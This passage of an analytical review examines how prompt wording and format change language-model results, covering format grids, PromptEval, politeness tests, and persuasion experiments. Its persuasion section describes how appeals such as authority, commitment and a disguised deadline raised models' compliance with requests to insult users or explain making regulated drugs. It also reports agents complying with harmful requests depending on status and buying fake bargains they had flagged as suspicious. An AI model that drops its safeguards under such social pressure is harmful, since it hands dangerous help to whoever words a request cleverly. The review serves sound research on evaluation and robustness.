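LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each tested with ten random formats. Later papers often quote this number, but it is the maximum over many tasks and settings, and the median spread was 7.5 points. Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with 320 formats, at a cost of under $10 per task, and found a maximum spread of 56 points and a median of 6.4. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the spread.

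The choice of format could also reverse comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the probability that the other led by at least two points with a different format was 14%. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so most were probably not just sampling error.

### Newer models and attempts at a cure

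Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated the exercise on eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with one to nine billion parameters. They used 52 tasks from the collection that Sclar and colleagues used, ten formats built from six components, and two demonstrations in each prompt.

The measured sensitivity to format depended heavily on how they obtained the answer. In probability ranking, software picks the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability. With this method, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats, averaged over tasks, was between 1.5 and 4.5 points, depending on the model. When the model wrote out its answer and software checked for an exact match, the standard deviation rose to between 5.5 and 16 points. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 1.5 to 16 points, and typical accuracy fell from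 66% to 55%. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt may therefore come from rigid answer matching, though chatbot users see only the written answers.

Sclar and colleagues also used probability ranking for their main results, which allows a rough comparison. For ten formats, the spread is typically about three times the standard deviation, so the newer models would have average spreads of roughly 5 to 14 points. The older ones averaged about 10. This gives little reason to think that small models had become much more stable.

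Seleznyov and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the spread, and Batch Calibration worked best. It averages the log-probability that the model gives each answer across a batch of items, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on every item. If a format makes the model favour "A" regardless of the question, the subtraction removes that preference. Batch Calibration raised accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six, with no training and almost no extra computation. This suggests that many formats lower accuracy more by pushing the model towards one answer on every item than by making it misread particular questions.

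A weakness of Batch Calibration is that it treats a frequent answer as a sign of bias, even when the answer is frequent because it is usually right. When Seleznyov and colleagues altered the tasks so that one class made up 90% of the items, Batch Calibration's performance fell the most relative to the other methods.

Averaging the predicted probabilities over several formats reduced the spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could skew the average. Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats raised accuracy far more than any training-free method, but significantly reduced the spread on only one model.

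Later work on training supports the same conclusion. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four base models with up to eight billion parameters on 48 datasets, using several templates for each, and tested them on 11 datasets from new kinds of task. The templates were handwritten and varied in both wording and structure. The simplest schedule, which puts only one template in each training batch, most reliably improved performance with the worst template. For Llama 3.2 1B, the worst-template score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. But under every method they tried, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40–57% of performance.

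Two more elaborate methods added a penalty when equivalent prompts led to different output probabilities or different internal representations. Both reduced the differences they penalised during training, but the improvement mostly did not carry over to new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik also found that the parameter updates from different templates conflicted in sign on 57–64% of parameters, which may be why mixing all the templates of an example in one batch worked less well. It is unclear whether any of this applies to much larger models, which have usually had far more varied training.

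### A scaling law for stability?

A grid of formats leaves out most of the ways people reword a request. Xie and colleagues used looser rules to expand 12,000 instructions into their 132,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each instruction twice under each of five strategies: paraphrase, irrelevant context, a change of style, added vagueness, and typos. Qwen-plus responded to every prompt, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored the responses from 1 to 100.

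For each instruction, Xie and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores. Across the 12,000 instructions, a straight line fitted the relation fairly well:

mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation, with R² = 0.70

They call this a "Scaling Law of Prompt Performance Stability". They interpret it to mean that prompts that perform better are also more robust to rewording, and that the same linguistic features, mainly technical terms and explicit directions, cause both.

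The scale of the scores offers a simpler explanation. No score can exceed 100, so an instruction can only have a mean near the top if almost all of its versions score near the top, and then they can't differ by much. For scores between 1 and 100, the largest possible standard deviation at a given mean is

σ_max = √((100 − mean) × (mean − 1))

This is 49.5 in the middle of the scale, about 22 at a mean of 95, and zero at 100. The limit alone doesn't produce the fitted line, since most instructions lie well below it. But suppose good responses score about 94, and the others fall short by varying amounts, with small shortfalls common and large ones rare. If the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, their mean equals their standard deviation, and the relation becomes

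mean = 94 − standard deviation

The slope of −1 and the intercept of 94 are very close to the fitted values, although the calculation doesn't involve the wording of prompts. This doesn't prove that the shortfalls are exponential, but it does mean that a ceiling alone would produce about the same line as the one Xie and colleagues found.

Unlike theirs, the ceiling explanation also predicts that instructions on which the model consistently does very badly should be stable, because scores have a floor as well. Instability should then peak at middling scores. Xie and colleagues would hardly have seen the low-scoring side of this pattern. In their later tests on six kinds of task, the average judge scores for unrefined prompts all fell between 73 and 84.

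One of their own counts is hard to reconcile with a strong relation between mean and standard deviation. They split the instructions at the median of each, and 3,247 of the 12,000 were in the better half on both, compared with an expected 3,000 if the two were unrelated. An R² of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.84, which would put about 4,900 instructions in that group if the data were roughly normal. A minority of instructions with very low means and very large deviations could produce both the high R² and the low count, but then the line would mainly describe those instructions rather than ordinary ones.

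The scoring method may also account for part of the spread within each group. The judge saw all 11 responses to an instruction together and was told to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences.

Xie and colleagues also ran an intervention, which is better evidence about causes. They used a program to add technical terms and explicit directions to prompts, and the standard deviation fell on all six kinds of task. For code, it fell from 13.0 to 7.7 while the mean rose from 77.2 to 83.2. For creative writing, it fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. If the fitted line described cause and effect, the mean for creative writing should have risen by about 5 points. Scores on health questions fell slightly too. The added details can also change the task. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list became a request for a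 particular sorting algorithm, and answers to a narrower request should vary less.

Specific prompts seem to give more uniform responses, which may be useful to a developer, but the evidence for a general law linking quality to stability is weak. A fairer test would compare instructions with the same mean score.

### Estimating many templates from a few runs

FormatSpread saves money by concentrating on the highest- and lowest-scoring formats, so it reveals little about those in between. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the score of every template in a pool, then uses these estimates to calculate the median and other quantiles. In tests, it used about 1% of the possible runs.

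The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix a pool of templates and a set of items, and decide how many runs to pay for.
2. Choose which template to run on which item. The program repeatedly picks a template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items it has not yet met. This keeps both templates and items evenly covered.
3. Run these pairs and score each response as 1 or 0.
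4. Fit the formula given earlier, which predicts the probability of a correct answer from the quality of the template, θᵢ, and the difficulty of the item, βⱼ. The program picks the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop.
5. Estimate each template's score by combining the answers it received with predictions for the items it never met.
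6. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

The formula for the fifth step is

Ŝᵢ = λᵢ × (observed accuracy of template i) + (1 − λᵢ) × (average predicted probability on the other items)

where λᵢ is the share of items that were run with template i. Suppose a template has been run on 20 of 100 items and got 14 right, and the fitted model predicts an average of 0.60 on the other 80. The estimate is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.62. The raw accuracy of 0.70 was too high because the template had met slightly easier items, or had been lucky.

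PromptEval's statistical model estimates the distribution of accuracy across templates better than raw accuracies would, because a response to one template also provides information about the item, which helps in judging every other template tested on it. With 200 runs over 100 templates, each template gets two runs, so its raw accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The estimated distribution would then be much too wide even if all the templates were equally good.

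A further version also shares information between templates. It describes each template by a list of features, which are either counts, such as the number of colons and line breaks, or a numerical summary of the text from an embedding model. It then computes θᵢ as a weighted sum of these features, so that results from similar templates inform the estimate for a template with hardly any runs.

#### Assumptions

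As noted earlier, the formula can't represent a template that helps on some items and hurts on others. Describing templates by countable features also assumes that the features contribute separately. In the invented grid above, where numerals worked badly with line breaks and well with commas, a weighted sum would get the combinations wrong. The basic version avoids this problem by fitting a separate θ for every template, but it needs more runs.

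Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and items grow. They assume that the formula is correct and that its parameters can be recovered from the data, so the proof can't show that the method works on a particular benchmark. The method also doesn't help with choosing the pool.

#### Measured error

The more convincing evidence comes from datasets where the full results are known. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 rule-made templates, hid nearly all the results, and compared estimates from the rest with the full data. They did the same with Mizrahi and colleagues' LMentry and BIG-bench Hard results, which include up to 259 templates per task. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average gap between the true and estimated quantiles.

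Even the basic version had much smaller errors than raw accuracy on all three benchmarks. With 200 runs per task, about 0.8% of the total for MMLU, the better versions estimated the median accurately. The 5% and 95% quantiles needed more runs, which is a drawback for readers who care most about the worst case. The advantage over raw accuracy shrank with only a fifth of the templates, so the method is most useful for large pools of templates.

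They give exact errors for a related test, in which they varied the prompt of a model judge, a language model that scores other models' responses. GPT-4o-mini compared the responses of four chat models with reference responses under 100 different judging prompts. From 2% of the 80,500 possible runs, the average error in the estimated win rates was:

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
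|---|---|
| Raw averages | 6.5 to 7.7 |
| PromptEval, basic version | 1.7 to 3.1 |
| PromptEval with text embeddings | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The judging prompt also changed the ranking of the four models in 36% of cases. The models were chosen for their similar ability, so an error of even 1 point might put two of them in the wrong order.

In the full MMLU data, the gap between a model's best and worst template within a single subject averaged around 10 points for most models, but it was much smaller when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects. Templates that helped in one subject often did nothing or did harm in another, so their effects partly cancelled. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average score with every template. A developer whose product deals with one narrow subject should therefore expect the prompt to matter more than the overall benchmark score suggests.

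## Testing one feature of a prompt in a controlled experiment

To test one feature of a prompt, researchers write two prompts that differ only in that feature, run each one many times and compare the results. They can use this method to study features that interest people more than the separators, labels and phrasings in a grid of formats, which shows how far accuracy depends on those details. For example, users may want to know whether saying please helps, and developers may want to know whether a model will drop a refusal when someone cites an expert.

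### Writing a matched pair

The prompt with the feature is the treatment, and the prompt without it is the control. Each combination of model, request and prompt makes up one cell of the experiment. If a fraction p_T of the m runs in the treatment cell show the behaviour, and a fraction p_C of the m runs in the control cell, then

Effect = p_T − p_C

Standard error = √( (p_T(1 − p_T) + p_C(1 − p_C)) / m )

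With 1,000 runs per cell and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two cells is 2.2 percentage points, so researchers can detect an effect of 5 or 6 points. Getting enough runs only takes money, but writing two prompts that differ in only one feature is harder. Suppose the treatment says that a famous chemist is asking, while the control just asks the question. The treatment is longer, mentions chemistry and sets up a fictional scene, and any of these could change the response. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by putting the same chemist and the same stranger in both prompts and changing only which of them asks.

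Researchers should also settle the hypothesis, wordings, scoring rule and main comparison before they see the results, to guard against p-hacking. The scoring rule alone can determine whether a feature appears to have an effect.

### Politeness, formatting and the pass standard

Generative AI Labs, a research group at the Wharton School, tests popular advice about prompts in a series called Prompting Science Reports. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of politeness and formatting on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65%. Later reports cover step-by-step reasoning, threats and offers of tips, and expert personas.

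The baseline prompt asked for the correct answer and told the model to state it in a fixed format. A second prompt left out the formatting instruction. The other two began with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each prompt at temperature zero, for a total of 158,400 runs.

Meincke and colleagues used three rules to decide whether the model had passed a question, based on its 100 responses. The strictest requires all 100 to be right, the next at least 90, and the loosest at least 51. The table gives the approximate share of questions passed under each rule, calculated from the differences they report between each score and a 25% guessing baseline.

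| Model and prompt | All 100 right | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formatted | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, unformatted | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, polite | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, commanding | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, formatted | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini, unformatted | 17% | 23% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini, polite | 15% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini, commanding | 16% | 23% | 37% |

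The standard for counting a question as correct changes GPT-4o's score with the formatted prompt by about 17 points, more than any change of prompt does. It also determines whether formatting seems to matter. If all 100 answers must be right, dropping the formatting instruction lowers GPT-4o's score by about 9 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 12. If a majority is enough, the two prompts differ by only about 1 point for GPT-4o and 3 for GPT-4o mini, and neither difference is significant. Formatting is "consistently important", as Meincke and colleagues call it, only under the stricter standards.

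The formatting instruction therefore seems to make the model's correct answers more repeatable without greatly increasing the number of questions it gets right. One possible reason is that an unformatted response contains more text before the answer, so small chance differences between runs have more opportunity to grow. A scorer may also find it harder to locate the answer in free text.

The polite and commanding prompts scored close to the unformatted one, so they apparently lacked the formatting instruction too, and the fair comparison is among these three. There are 18 such comparisons (three pairs of prompts, three standards, two models). Only one was significant at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. In that comparison, GPT-4o mini did better with the polite prompt than with the commanding one when a majority was enough.

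#### Choosing a standard

Meincke and colleagues suggest the strictest standard where users can't tolerate any error, the middle one where they would accept a human level of error, and the loosest where they ask several times and take the majority answer. Developers often use a much more lenient rule, pass@k, which passes a question if at least one of k attempts is right. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

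P(all k runs right) = pᵏ

P(at least one of k runs right) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that gets a question right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of ten right answers in a row, but only a 37% chance of 100 in a row. A model that gets it right 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one right answer in 100 runs. A score that requires every answer to be right, or at least one, therefore means little unless the report gives the number of runs. The average share of right answers over all runs is more useful to somebody who asks a question once, but none of the three standards measures it.

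Meincke and colleagues also report that, with the formatted prompt and the strictest standard, neither model did significantly better than random guessing. The comparison uses a guessing score of 25%, which under that standard requires picking one option at random for each question and repeating it 100 times. Picking at random afresh each time would almost never give 100 correct answers in a row, and would give 51 or more on fewer than one question in a million. Compared with that kind of guessing, a score of 30% is very good. The low strict scores show that the models were inconsistent on difficult questions, but they don't show that the models' answers were no better than guesses.

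#### Opposite effects on single questions

For GPT-4o, politeness had a near-zero average effect but opposite effects on individual questions, as did the templates in Sadrieh's experiments. The share of right answers differed by 61 points between the polite and commanding prompts on one question, and by 63 points in the other direction on another. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction. Averaged over all 198 questions, the first ten would shift the score by 1.6 points and the second ten by 2.0 points the opposite way, a net shift of less than half a point.

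Most of these differences are too large to be explained by selecting the most extreme results from 198 comparisons. The published p-values are not corrected for this selection, but 17 of the 20 differences remain significant under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by 198. This assumes that the 100 runs are independent, which is uncertain at temperature zero.

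These effects are of little use to someone writing a prompt, because Meincke and colleagues could not explain why one wording worked better on a given question. They tested only one polite phrase and one command, so they could not separate the effect of politeness from that of the exact words.

### Persuasion and refusal

The same group found much larger effects when they measured compliance instead of accuracy. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, made two requests that GPT-4o mini often refuses. One asked it to insult the user and the other to explain how to make a regulated drug. They combined each request with seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers:

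- Authority: an expert supports the request.
- Commitment: the model first agrees to something milder.
- Liking: the user praises the model.
- Reciprocity: the user does the model a favour first.
- Scarcity: time is short.
- Social proof: others have already complied.
- Unity: the user claims a bond with the model.

Each principle had a treatment and a control for each request, which gives 28 cells. The study ran 1,000 conversations per cell at temperature 1, for a total of 28,000, and a model judge decided whether each response complied. Compliance averaged 33.3% in the control cells and 72.0% in the treatment cells.

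| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, treatment | Drug, control | Drug, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

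The seven control prompts for the drug request all ask for the same thing, and none contains an appeal that should persuade anyone. Yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across them, a larger difference than almost any appeal produced. Incidental wording, such as whether the user first asks for a favour or mentions a study, evidently had a very large influence on this model. Praise couldn't raise compliance with the drug request because the control prompt for praise already worked nearly every time.

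Some controls also contain cues against complying. The authority control has someone with no knowledge of AI vouch for the request, and the social proof control gives the compliance rate among other models as only 8%. If a model complies more often with the 92% prompt than with the 8% prompt, the high figure may encourage compliance, the low one may discourage it, or both. A third prompt with no figure would separate these effects, though it would be shorter and match the others less well.

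The commitment pair had the largest effect, but it is also the furthest from changing only one feature. The treatment adds an exchange in which the model complies with a milder request. That exchange may create something like a commitment, but it also demonstrates the kind of answer the user wants. Models follow demonstrations in ordinary tasks that involve no social pressure, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model behaves consistently for the reasons people do.

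When Meincke and colleagues tested three more insults and two more drugs in 70,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, the rate was already near zero or near 100%. Across 54,000 conversations that excluded those extremes, compliance rose by an average of 10 points, with a rise of about 15 points for insults and 2 for drugs. Excluding the extremes makes the average effect look larger than it would be over all requests.

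### How much 28,000 conversations can show

If we treat the first experiment's 28,000 observations as independent, the margin of error is about 1 point either side of the 39-point rise. That margin is right for predicting how GPT-4o mini would respond if someone ran exactly these prompts again. But most readers want to know what would happen with other appeals to authority or other compliments, and the experiment contains only a few examples of each.

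Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. Neighbours resemble each other, so the thousandth interview in a village adds little about the country. The design effect measures how much this clustering inflates the variance of an average:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per cell and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cells. If ρ is 0, the cells don't differ and every run counts as a separate observation, whereas if ρ is 1, all runs in a cell give the same result and together they count as one.

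Suppose ρ is 0.1. With 1,000 runs per cell, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9. Dividing 28,000 by this gives about 280, so for generalising to new wordings the whole experiment carries about as much information as 280 independent runs. More runs per cell would barely help:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 100 | 2,800 | 257 |
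| 28 | 1,000 | 28,000 | 278 |
| 28 | 10,000 | 280,000 | 280 |
| 280 | 100 | 28,000 | 2,569 |

The second and fourth rows use the same amount of model time, but the fourth is about nine times as informative because it spreads the runs over ten times as many wordings. The extra work is writing and checking 280 prompts.

The assumed ρ of 0.1 is low. The rates in the persuasion table imply about 0.45 among cells in the same condition, which would make 28,000 conversations equivalent to about 62 independent ones. But those cells differ in request and principle as well as wording, and comparing each treatment with its own control removes some of that variation. Measuring how much of the variation comes from wording alone would require testing several wordings for each principle and request.

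A simpler check is to treat each matched pair as one observation. The 14 differences between treatment and control have a mean of 39 points and a standard error of 9, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 58 points. The two pairs for each principle use similar wording, so it's safer to average them and use seven observations. The interval then widens to about 9 to 68 points, which still excludes zero. The data therefore support the claim that appeals of this kind raised compliance in GPT-4o mini, but the typical size of the increase is very uncertain.

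Even these intervals are calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of possible appeals, which they were not. Meincke and colleagues say they calibrated the prompts differently for each principle, to avoid rates near zero or 100%. They acknowledge that minor changes in wording might work less well, and warn against ranking the principles by the results. On the project's web page, they add that other ways of expressing authority or scarcity gave varied results, though the overall pattern was the same. In the paper, they call their findings an "existence proof", which is fair because a few successful wordings are enough to show that persuasion can work.

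### What the second study changed

The 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues dropped the insults and tested drug requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three newer models that produced reasoning before they answered. It covered six substances and seven principles, with two prompts per principle. Each combination was run 500 times on each model, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

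| Principle | Control | Treatment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was significant for 19. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to one company's models. The effect in a single case can be much larger than the average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when the user's prompt said the person asking was "your sister". This 60-point rise is nearly three times the average for unity and almost four times the overall average.

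Meincke and colleagues chose the requests more systematically than in the first study. They started from official US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, grouped the substances by type and tried every candidate in a pilot. They then drew one substance from each of six groups, considering only those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This makes an effect easier to detect because compliance can rise or fall. But because of this selection, 35.3% does not estimate how often these models help with such requests in general. The same appeals might have no effect for a substance that a model refuses every time.

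Newer models often give part of an answer, so scoring also became finer, with a model judge placing each response in one of three classes. Partial compliance meant naming the chemicals but withholding details such as quantities or temperatures. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people checked the judge on 70 conversations and that the headline rates count any response that complied at all. The 16-point rise therefore need not mean an equal rise in usable instructions.

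The second study again used one pair of prompts for each principle, inserting the names of the six substances. Testing six substances and three models helps generalise the results to other substances and models, but there are still only seven pairs from which to generalise to other appeals. If the seven differences in the table count as seven observations, the 95% interval for the average effect runs from about 6 to 26 points. Without commitment, the average falls to 12 points. As in the first study, the commitment treatment included an earlier answer to an easier request, but its control did not.

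#### Are newer models harder to persuade?

The effect fell from 39 points to 16, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. They also point out that the earlier study used an easier request, the insult. But in that study the rise for the drug request was 38 points, almost the same as for the insult, so removing the insults cannot explain the fall. The drug in the first study may have been an easier request than the six in the second. The models, prompts and scoring also changed, so we can't tell from the two averages how much of the fall is due to the models. Running both sets of prompts on both generations of models would separate these explanations.

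The way the researchers developed the new prompts makes the comparison even harder. They told Dolan that newer models often recognise a simple persuasion tactic, and that compliance then plummets. The reasoning one model produced before its answer described the user as trying to butter it up. To test scarcity, the researchers had to hide a scheduled reboot in a long list of dull technical details so that the time pressure did not look artificial.

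If an obvious appeal lowers compliance and a subtle one raises it, "scarcity raises compliance" is too broad. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a skilled writer who knows these principles can find a wording that works. That claim may be more relevant to a developer worried about misuse, because attackers also keep trying until something works. But the researchers' first attempts with simple tactics failed on the newer models, which weakens their further claim that persuasion raises compliance without special expertise.

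#### Why the appeals work

Meincke and colleagues suggest that the models learned these responses from human text, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human ratings reinforced them, but they say they don't know. A less social explanation would also fit many of the results: the models may estimate the user's purpose from clues in the prompt. A chemistry question is more likely to have a legitimate purpose if it comes from a famous chemist rather than a stranger, or if students commonly ask it. A model that used such clues would comply more often even if it had no tendency to defer to anyone.

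Testing a famous person from an unrelated field, such as a footballer who wants help with chemistry, can help distinguish the two explanations. Fame should still raise compliance if the model defers to status, but should hardly change it if the model is estimating the user's purpose. Matched pairs suit this sort of question well because each explanation can have its own control.

### Other models and other behaviours

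Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill ran a cleaner test of status by giving pairs of AI agents roles with unequal power, such as judge and lawyer or head teacher and teacher. Rambler's *Учёные выяснили, что ИИ научились перенимать социальные привычки*, a Russian news item, reports that the arguments were identical and only the speaker's status differed. Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, changed its position about 25% of the time when the argument came from the lower-status role and nearly 31% when it came from the higher one. All the models tested showed the same bias. Agents in the lower-status role were more likely to follow harmful requests, a finding Burton (2026) also reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*.

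According to Rambler, telling the models to ignore the roles greatly reduced the bias in large GPT models but hardly changed it in smaller open ones, and the bias faded in all the models as conversations went on. So an effect measured in the first exchange, as it was for most of the persuasion prompts, may not hold in a long conversation.

Pressure can have opposite effects on different models. Inc. Russia describes a University of Arizona study that tested seven older models on 100 false claims. When researchers repeated a claim up to 50 times, ChatGPT 3.5 agreed in 12.3% of its responses. When they instead used 33 messages that ran from mild disagreement to insults, its rate fell to 2.6%, and most other models also agreed less often. But DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%. An average over the seven models would have hidden this difference. Some of DeepSeek's increase may not reflect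 real agreement, because it often replied sarcastically and the researchers couldn't always tell whether it agreed.

The same design works for behaviour other than refusal. In November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks had nine current models choose Christmas gifts from invented online shops. In 3,240 of the trials, one product was a fake bargain with a perfect rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price a quarter or a fifth of normal. According to *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian report on the experiment, the models chose the fake in 19% of cases when the user stated no preference, 40% when the user asked for the best product, and 53% when the user asked for the best value.

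The 34-point rise is an average over very different models. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose the fake in 360 trials, so the instruction made no difference to it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 60% of trials. The fake's position in the list mattered about as much as the instruction. Models bought it in 65% of cases when it came first and 34% when it came anywhere else, so an experiment that always listed it first would have found a much higher overall rate.

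The three instructions also set different goals. Someone who wants the best value wants a low price, so a model that gives price more weight is following the instruction, even if it then fails to detect that the offer is implausible. Models called the offer suspicious in 315 trials and bought it anyway in 137 of them, which is clearer evidence of a fault.

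## Collecting prompts from real use

Conversation logs, which record what people typed to a chatbot and what it replied, contain requests that few researchers would think to write into a grid or a matched pair. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) quotes a user who typed only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". It is unclear whether this person wants advice on the price, the repairs or the paperwork. Adding typos to a benchmark question would not produce such a prompt, because it changes the spelling but leaves the request complete.

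Logs also contain follow-up messages. About 41% of the conversations in WildChat have more than one turn, and people often change the subject. One user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asked for code for a web page that splits a bill. The grids and matched pairs described so far mostly use single prompts, so they don't measure any effect of earlier messages on later ones.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

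Much of the research on real prompts uses two conversation logs from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat through two free chatbots they put on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of conversations from their own website, where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side.

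| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Users, counted by internet address | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | 25, with Vicuna as the default |
| Average user message, in tokens | 296 | 70 |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |

Neither site required an account. WildChat users had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm separately that Zhao and colleagues could publish their conversations. LMSYS users consented by accepting the website's terms of use. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced internet addresses with codes. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained personal information. They deliberately left in duplicates and low-quality messages.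 They also kept unsafe content so that others could study it, and a moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations.

The users were unusual. Zheng and colleagues describe most LMSYS-Chat-1M users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe models and enter adversarial and explicit prompts early on. Zhao and colleagues expect that many WildChat users worked in IT or found the link on Reddit, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted sexual or offensive content. The two datasets also differ in topic. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both, showed a cluster of requests for Midjourney image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

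### Newer logs and usage studies

Zhao and colleagues kept their chatbots running, and WildChat-4.8M now extends to July 2025. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) also uses model comparisons from April to July 2025 from Chatbot Arena, one of the sources of LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues instead gathered 142,808 conversations that people had made public through share links on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. The conversations run from April 2023 to October 2025 and include the citations and reasoning that the platforms displayed. But people presumably share a conversation because it was impressive, useful or funny, so dull and failed ones are probably scarce.

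Companies can draw a random sample of their own traffic. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analysed a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. A summary by the HBS AI Institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts it at 1.5 million. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations, and programming made up a relatively small share. When Zheng and colleagues grouped LMSYS prompts by topic, most concerned coding and software. Treating LMSYS as typical of ordinary use would therefore greatly overstate how much of that use is programming.

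Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat-4.8M with Microsoft's logs from Bing Copilot. WildChat users as a group resembled the most active Copilot users. By late summer 2024, 55% of WildChat tasks were requests for generated text and 17% were requests for simple facts, compared with 12% and 49% of Copilot tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical users. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, because people who reach a chatbot through a search engine are likely to ask it for facts.

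### Why comparing logged prompts can mislead

Even with a million conversations, sorting prompts by some feature and comparing the results doesn't by itself show that the feature caused the difference, because people who write different prompts usually want different things. Someone who writes three paragraphs of background may need help with a legal dispute, while someone who writes five words may want the name of a capital city. If long prompts fail more often, the reason may be that the requests are harder.

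The following invented log contains 2,000 requests. Each cell gives the number of successful responses out of the number of prompts.

| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 80 of 200 (40%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| All tasks | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

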